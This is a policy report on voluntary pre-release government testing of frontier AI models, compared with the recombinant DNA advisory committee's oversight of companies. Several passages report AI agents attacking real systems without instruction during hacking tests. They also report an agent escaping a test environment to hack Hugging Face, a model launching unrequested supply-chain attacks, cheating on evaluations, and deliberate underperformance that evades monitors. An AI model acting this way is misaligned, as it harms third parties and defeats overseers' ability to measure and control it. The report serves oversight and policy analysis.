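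Testing a capable model with its protections off can cause harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking exercise. In 10 of the 122 runs of the exercise, which AISI had carried out with several models, agents had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, although nobody had told them to. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. AISI had tested both models in configurations that were not on sale. AISI disclosed the incident itself and described changes to its security on 1 October.

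The developer usually decides how long an outside tester has. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Government institutes may get more time than private testers, but the developers have not published how long they give the institutes.

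Short testing periods tend to make a model look less capable than it is. AISI found in 2026 that agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power than the usual limit. A tester with four days has less opportunity to run such tests. AISI also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes raw scores less reliable. Models can also notice when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where models believe that nobody is watching.

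After the test, the institute and the developer both know the result. AISI publishes some of its findings. Developers usually report evaluation results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, but often give little detail about how the testers obtained them. The developer then decides whether to release the model and with which protections, and neither institute can stop the release.

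A developer that declines faces no penalty under this arrangement. AISI can still test the model once it is on sale, or download it if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work. AISI has tested open-weight models from Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July 2026, it and CAISI assessed another, Kimi K3, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Governments can use these tests to learn about models already in circulation, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

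### The directive of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate scheme covering only models' hacking ability. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the scheme. The order gave NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role.

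The agencies write classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The order calls those models "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

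Thirty days is therefore the maximum, counted back from the model's release to selected partners rather than to the public. If the partners get the model some weeks before the public does, the government may have it for more than 30 days before public release. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or advance clearance for new models.

The Congressional Research Service said in July that the scheme could miss important risks if major developers declined to take part, if the threshold covered too few models, or if the review was too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. Companies that cooperate more closely with the security agencies might face more searching questions about how they built and trained their models.

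Companies may also find it harder to decline a review than the order suggests. The administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary review. According to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026), the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

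### A framework that nobody can read

On 3 August a White House official said that the testing framework was complete, but gave no details of what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Anthropic was invited to a meeting about the tests on 4 August, and OpenAI and Google reportedly were too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the tests at the White House the week before. The government was inviting the companies to take part and did not compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

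The timing made the secrecy more conspicuous. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then said that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during security tests.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework did not require the government to release the results or name the participants. A day earlier, a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objected that the large companies had been able to read the framework, while open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, had mostly not seen it.

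This is a fair complaint, although the order does let any developer ask whether its model is covered. Open-source developers also have a more basic difficulty, because the scheme depends on a company being able to give a model to the government first, then to partners, then to the public. A developer who publishes the weights gives them to everyone at once, and would have to postpone publication to take part.

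Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the terms on which companies gave access. It argued that the government could use a secret review to influence which models reach the public and who may use them. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House replied that tests related to national security could contain classified information. It also declined to publish all the unclassified material, with a spokesperson saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

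The government soon handed over 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who published an account of them on 15 September, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. These reasons hardly apply to the names of participating companies, the length of access or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

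In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised a different problem. Under the order, the director of the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposed that government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities and staff. It also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The government could adopt both proposals without revealing any tests, although an extra assessor would add time to a review limited to 30 days.

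In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request, citing an unnamed senior official and another person who knew of it, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. Because AISI's access depends on the goodwill of American companies, it can lose that access through a decision in Washington even when the companies are willing to cooperate.

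### The accord of 29 September

Trump announced a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) signed an accord promising to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

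The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials in early December. They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January, according to a White House statement summarised in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

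These commitments concern the companies' own controls and private auditors, so Meta's signature does not show that it joined the government's testing scheme. OpenAI had already named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside evaluators. It promised them deep access to its internal models and systems, in some cases including unreleased models, and cited the accord as one reason, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the same week as the announcement, California sued OpenAI over what it alleged were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

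The private evaluators may see more of a company's internal workings than a government institute does. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Anthropic has given staff of the consulting firm Accenture employee-level access. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic and helps promote its tools to companies, and METR has acknowledged that its free access to companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The companies can also limit the evaluators' access or stop working with them. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies chose their own evaluators. The administration has not publicly answered that question.

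### GPT-6 Astra, from access to release

The testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a test can work when the developer cooperates. AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September 2026, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. Altman said OpenAI had also submitted it to the American government.

OpenAI had its own reason for caution because Astra was its first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

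AISI examined, among other things, whether Astra would go beyond its instructions. In a simulation, it recorded how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that the targets rely on instead of attacking them directly. AISI found that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about similar behaviour, finding Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour.

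The two results can both be right. OpenAI simulated the everyday work of its employees, while AISI chose a situation that gave the model an opportunity to attack. Astra is also better at hacking than earlier models, so some of the increase may come from attacks they could not carry out. Still, a customer who read only the system card would have expected Astra to overstep less often than its predecessor, but AISI found a setting where it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is a good reason to let an outside body design some of the tests.

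OpenAI made several changes before the release:

- It encrypted saved copies of the model and limited who could use them.
- It monitored all internal work in which Astra used tools, and the system could alert a person able to stop it.
- It required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it widely, and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules.
- For customers, it added a similar monitoring system and trained the model to be harder to trick into giving dangerous help.

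OpenAI attributed the internal controls to the Hugging Face break-in and to its own judgement that Astra might be Critical. Its seven-point overview of Astra's safety does not mention a government test, so it offers no evidence that AISI's finding led to any of these changes. AISI published the finding on 28 September, 25 days after the release, so the first customers could not have known about it when they started using Astra, though OpenAI may have.

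The system card also reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately perform badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI had not found that Astra did this on its own initiative, but if a later model did, a government institute testing it could underestimate its dangerous abilities.

### Who has taken part

No public register lists the models that governments have tested before release. The institutes' publications, the companies' statements and press reports give a partial record.

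| Model or company | What is on record |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | Both institutes tested it before release, according to AISI |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Both institutes tested it before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | AISI tested a pre-release version for misaligned behaviour in 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | AISI tested it before release; Altman said that the US government received it too |
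| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | AISI did not have it in September 2026, after its launch to selected US organisations, according to enikos.gr |
| Meta's models | Outside the American review programme in June 2026, according to Hale |

Anthropic gave AISI early access for years, but launched Mythos 5.1 without doing so. This was probably due more to the White House's request than to any reluctance by Anthropic. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, so AISI may have received the model later.

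The table cannot show the rate of participation. AISI does not claim to test every model. De Zoete wrote that it tests a range of models that represent leaps in capability. If a model is missing from AISI's publications, AISI may not have tested it, or may have tested it without publishing anything about it. The four models tested before release come from the two companies with the longest-standing agreements. The record contains no named test of an unreleased model from Google, Microsoft or xAI, although all three have signed agreements with CAISI.

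Much less is known about the American side. The government has not disclosed which models its agencies have examined under the June order, how many crossed the NSA's threshold, or whether any company delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because of a result. Altman's statement about Astra comes from the company that was tested, and no published government result confirms it. Since CAISI stopped publishing its findings, AISI has been the main public source on the results of these tests, and its access to new American models may now depend on Washington's permission.

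## How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Writers on AI who discuss the history of recombinant DNA focus mainly on the 1974 pause and the 1975 Asilomar conference. They have written much less about the four decades of committee work that followed, and almost nothing about how the RAC dealt with companies. Nuclear technology has attracted far more attention as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 articles that draw lessons from it for AI, and there seems to be no literature of that size on the RAC.

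### Lessons drawn from Asilomar

In 2015 Katja Grace published a case study of the Asilomar conference as a precedent for AI, with a short section on commercial involvement. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) summarises two of her analogies: both fields faced fairly new risks from a new technology, and in both the risks were hard to reason about. It also wrongly credits the conference with calling for the voluntary moratorium, which Paul Berg's committee had done seven months earlier. The conference met to decide how the work could resume, so it is a better precedent for ending a pause than for starting one.

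Two magazine articles cite the history as evidence that oversight need not hold back innovation. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* counts the RAC among the investigatory bodies that followed the conference, although NIH founded it four months before the conference and gave it only an advisory role. Quartz dates the committee to 1976 and says it "still functions", but it has not reviewed cases since 2018. The insulin case supports the articles' main point, since the RAC does not seem to have delayed Lilly much. Quartz also quotes Berg as saying that the guidelines "have proved remarkably effective", but the clean safety record is weak evidence of that.

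*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, probably makes the fullest comparison. It also covers nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 pause to a small community of researchers who shared norms and agreed that the risks were real. He doubts that AI has such a community, and notes that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it themselves. He would apply the genetic engineering model to AI that is cheap to develop but dangerous, and the nuclear model to AI that needs great resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. The largest models of 2026 fit the second description better, so by his reasoning the nuclear model is a better guide to them than recombinant DNA.

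His account of genetic engineering goes from Asilomar to the gene-editing tool CRISPR without discussing the RAC or the companies that voluntarily followed its rules, which affects two of his comparisons. He lists private-sector leadership of development as a similarity between the two fields. Companies do lead frontier AI, but university scientists with federal grants led early recombinant DNA work, which is why a funding condition could cover so much of it. He also says genetic engineering differs from AI because strict laws control work with physical materials such as cell cultures. This is true of clinical trials, but in 1977 Fredrickson's interagency committee could not find a law that clearly covered company laboratories.

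Vermeer repeats Berg's claim that all scientists in universities and industry observed the pause, but nobody could check this for industry. The pause was also short and covered only certain experiments, so it is weak evidence of whether companies would follow a long rulebook for years.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a paper about access to dangerous biological data, makes the most accurate use of this history. It cites the NIH Guidelines as an example of rules that bound only grantees and left much of the private sector with voluntary commitments. It recommends a neutral enforcer, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. The history supports both points, although some cities and states did make the Guidelines compulsory for companies. A neutral enforcer would have removed the conflict between NIH's roles as funder and overseer, but it could also have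 lacked an ecologist and fermentation experts, as the RAC did.

Other arguments about voluntary oversight of AI do not rely on this history, but some repeat old disputes. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the September accord between the White House and the companies as a step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. BBB National Programs, in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, objects that a voluntary review under the June order does not show that a company complies with any legal standard. In June 1980, RAC members had a similar worry about their own reviews.

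### The two schemes side by side

None of these works compares the RAC's scheme for companies with the testing of AI models, so the ratings below are this report's own, based on the records of the two schemes. They apply to companies that received no NIH funding.

| Part of the scheme | RAC | AI institutes | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The company's consent | The developer's consent | Close |
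| Reasons to join | Fear of a law, lawsuits, the FDA, public opinion | Fear of a law, government pressure, public opinion | Partial |
| Protection of secrets | Advance rulings, closed sessions | Confidentiality terms, classified tests | Partial |
| Power to stop a company | None, but NIH approved or refused | None, and no formal verdict | Partial |
| Openness | Public meetings, closed for some company cases | No public meetings, some findings published | Mostly absent |
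| Expertise | Weak on factories and ecology | Weak on behaviour outside the test | Close |
| Point of review | Each increase in volume, or a field trial | Usually shortly before release | Partial |

Companies in both periods had reason to fear a law. American AI developers may also feel pressure to keep up with their competitors. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) advises that participation in the June framework may become an industry norm. Judges in negligence cases could have measured companies against the Guidelines, which were public. The June framework would be harder to use this way because the government has not published it in full and its tests are classified.

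Government review is also more likely to delay an AI release than it was to delay Lilly's insulin. The insulin still had to go through clinical trials and FDA approval, so the RAC could examine the fermenters while Lilly was doing that work. An American AI developer does not have to wait for any federal approval, so a month of government testing could delay a release by a month. But the developer may learn something it could not find out alone, since the government's hacking tests are secret. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press, so it evidently expects some benefit.

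The two schemes protect secrets from different people. Under Part VI, companies mainly feared that competitors would read their applications. The June order makes access to models subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity" and other conditions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The government also keeps its tests secret from the public and, at least in part, from the developers. The possible loss is larger too, because a thief with a model's weights would have the whole product, while a leaked application could have revealed how a plasmid worked.

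Neither the RAC nor an AI institute could forbid a company to proceed, but NIH did rule on companies' requests. Lilly asked for permission to use 2,000 litres, and NIH granted it. A company that went ahead after a refusal would have known it was defying an official decision, and its neighbours or a court might have found out. An AI institute reports its findings and leaves the decision to the developer, so there is no refusal to defy. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), considers the June scheme voluntary in form but thinks it builds significant institutions, such as the NSA's benchmarks and the review period. These could later become compulsory, but the RAC's history shows that they need not. Part VI never became binding, and companies' field releases came under federal control through other statutes.

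Biosafety reviewers and AI testers have similar gaps in expertise. Local committees shared the RAC's weakness in ecology. In the 1987 survey, GAO found that 45 percent of committee chairs thought it important to have a member with a background in ecology, but only one committee had an ecologist. AI testers know how a model performs on their tasks, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested. Testers can also miss problems within those settings. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that if an agent books a flight, checking only the final booking will not reveal a serious mistake it made on the way.

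Independent experts were scarce in recombinant DNA research, and they are scarce in AI testing. In 1975 critics complained that some RAC members did the research they were regulating. A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on evaluations for the British government, expects that qualified people will have crossed paths with company staff during their careers.

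The timing of review differs more. Lilly returned to NIH as its volumes rose, so the reviewers saw the process at several scales. An institute may see a new AI model only when the developer is nearly ready to release it. That is late for some hazards that arise during testing, which is when agents broke into Hugging Face. NIH's containment rules covered the equivalent stage in biology, before anything left the laboratory. The nearest American equivalent for AI is the voluntary practices that CAISI and two security agencies issued in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government.

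Publishing a model's weights resembles deliberate release because the developer cannot recall the copies, whereas a company that sells access to a model on its own computers can withdraw that access. Review before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, whose developers find it hardest to fit into the June scheme.

### Companies at the centre

NIH first applied its Guidelines to scientists it could punish. By January 1980, when it added Part VI, universities had followed the Guidelines for three and a half years, and NIH had stopped one professor from spending his grant on recombinant DNA work. Companies could adopt tested rules and copy the kind of local committee many campuses already had. Some of the scientists they hired had probably trained under the rules.

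The AI institutes began with OpenAI and Anthropic, before any larger group had to follow testing rules, and they cannot punish anyone who refuses. Making testing a condition of research grants would not help much, because universities do not build frontier models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold that American states use to define a frontier model. Companies without NIH money did a small part of recombinant DNA research in 1976, but companies now do nearly all the work that worries AI regulators, so the same lack of legal authority over them leaves out much more of the hazard.

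A refusal to take part is easier to notice in AI testing because the leading developers are few and well known. By contrast, GAO could only estimate how many firms did recombinant DNA research, and about half had not registered. When Meta stayed outside the American programme in June 2026, reporters knew about it and the White House urged it to join. Smaller developers attract less attention, and Mondaq reports a forecast of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

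### Debate in public

The RAC's public meetings let outsiders see disagreement before a decision. The close vote on the first Berkeley field trial led to a smaller experiment. The published record later helped opponents show a court what the committee had overlooked, which helped correct those mistakes.

AI testing has no equivalent. AISI published its finding on GPT-6 Astra only after the model's release, and the American government has not named the companies in the June scheme. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions in public. He also warned that treating model safety as a national security matter could overshadow consumer protection and civil rights.

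The contrast is smaller for companies than for universities, since the RAC reviewed many industrial applications in closed session. But even then the public could learn that the committee had considered a company's process and what it had recommended. An AI institute could publish the same kind of information without revealing its tests.

### Evidence that moved in opposite directions

NIH relaxed the Guidelines as evidence about *E. coli* K-12 accumulated, which made compliance easier each year. By 1982 a company that followed them gave up very little. The voluntary scheme was therefore never tested in the hardest situation, where a company must choose between a profitable product and an inconvenient rule while the danger is growing.

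AI testing may face that challenge. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer et al., 2026), says that some risks that were hypothetical a year earlier have become documented concerns, as models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious. If they do, developers will have more to lose from an unfavourable finding, and the institutes will need more time to produce one.

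A measured capability is not yet a harm, and some of the evidence about AI is reassuring. Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of goals beyond the task at hand. But reassuring evidence is harder to accumulate for AI than it was in biology. Thousands of laboratories used the same strain, K-12, for years, so an experiment in 1977 could still inform a rule in 1981. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

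Testers also risk repeating the narrowing that Krimsky and Wright criticised, when the debate settled on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. The June order covers only hacking ability, so a model could fall below the NSA's threshold and still give dangerous help with biology, which AISI does test for.

### Laws that bind developers

When the RAC lost its role in field releases, the EPA and the USDA already had legal powers over pesticides and plant pests, and the FDA had long regulated drugs. No American agency has similar power over general-purpose AI models. The Associated Press contrasts these models with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests to publish the results and set national standards.

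Officials are now searching existing law for rules that could apply to AI, much as the interagency committee searched it in 1976 and 1977. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a White House group that is considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several developers for unfair or deceptive practices. It can act against a company that misleads its customers, but that power does not include a right to examine a model before release.

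The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, examine the model itself. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to restrict or withdraw a model resembles the EPA's power to suspend a permit, although the AI Act does not require developers to get a permit.

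California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible in the state, so they cover the major developers wherever they are based. None of the laws requires a government test before release. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers.

| Law | What the developer must do | Who checks |
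|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | State officials |
| New York, RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Broadly the same as California | State officials |
| Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Broadly the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Private auditors and state officials |

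Illinois has the strictest of the three state laws, but most of its duties begin only in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). A developer will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer's framework must also deal with risks from models that only its own staff use, so the law covers internal use, which a review before release would miss.

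Every laboratory under the NIH Guidelines followed the same text, whereas a developer under these state laws writes its own safety framework. An Illinois auditor will check whether the company kept to that framework. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. This is a good argument for a common standard but a weak one against audits, because without an audit the company alone would make those judgements, much as a company's own biosafety committee judged its factory after 1980. An auditor is also more independent than a committee made up mostly of employees.

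Singer and colleagues support California's approach, which they call "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence, which officials can check and use to write better rules. NIH's experience with gene therapy shows why checking is important, since researchers had failed to report most serious adverse events properly until NIH asked for them. Illinois can impose civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but these will probably matter little to a large developer unless the state can discover what the company has left out of its disclosures.

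The state AI laws could also become a national system or lead to one. Conflicting local rules were an argument for a federal recombinant DNA law too, although Congress never passed one. Mondaq already describes the three AI laws as a de facto national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match all three laws. In 1977, by contrast, scientists campaigned against the stricter bills in Congress. The AI developers may support the state laws because they prefer disclosure rules to licensing, which none of the three states requires.

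A federal bill, the American AI Security Act, would go much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or after substantially modifying them. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

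The bill would create the first real American counterpart to the EPA's permits for field trials, and it would cover biology as well as hacking. A security agency would conduct the reviews and might publish little about them, a weakness the RAC's critics would recognise. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to do the reviews instead. The bill has gone to two House committees, but the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Senator Kennedy's recombinant DNA bill lost support in 1977 as scientists grew less worried about the hazard, a problem that the AI bill's sponsors at least do not face.
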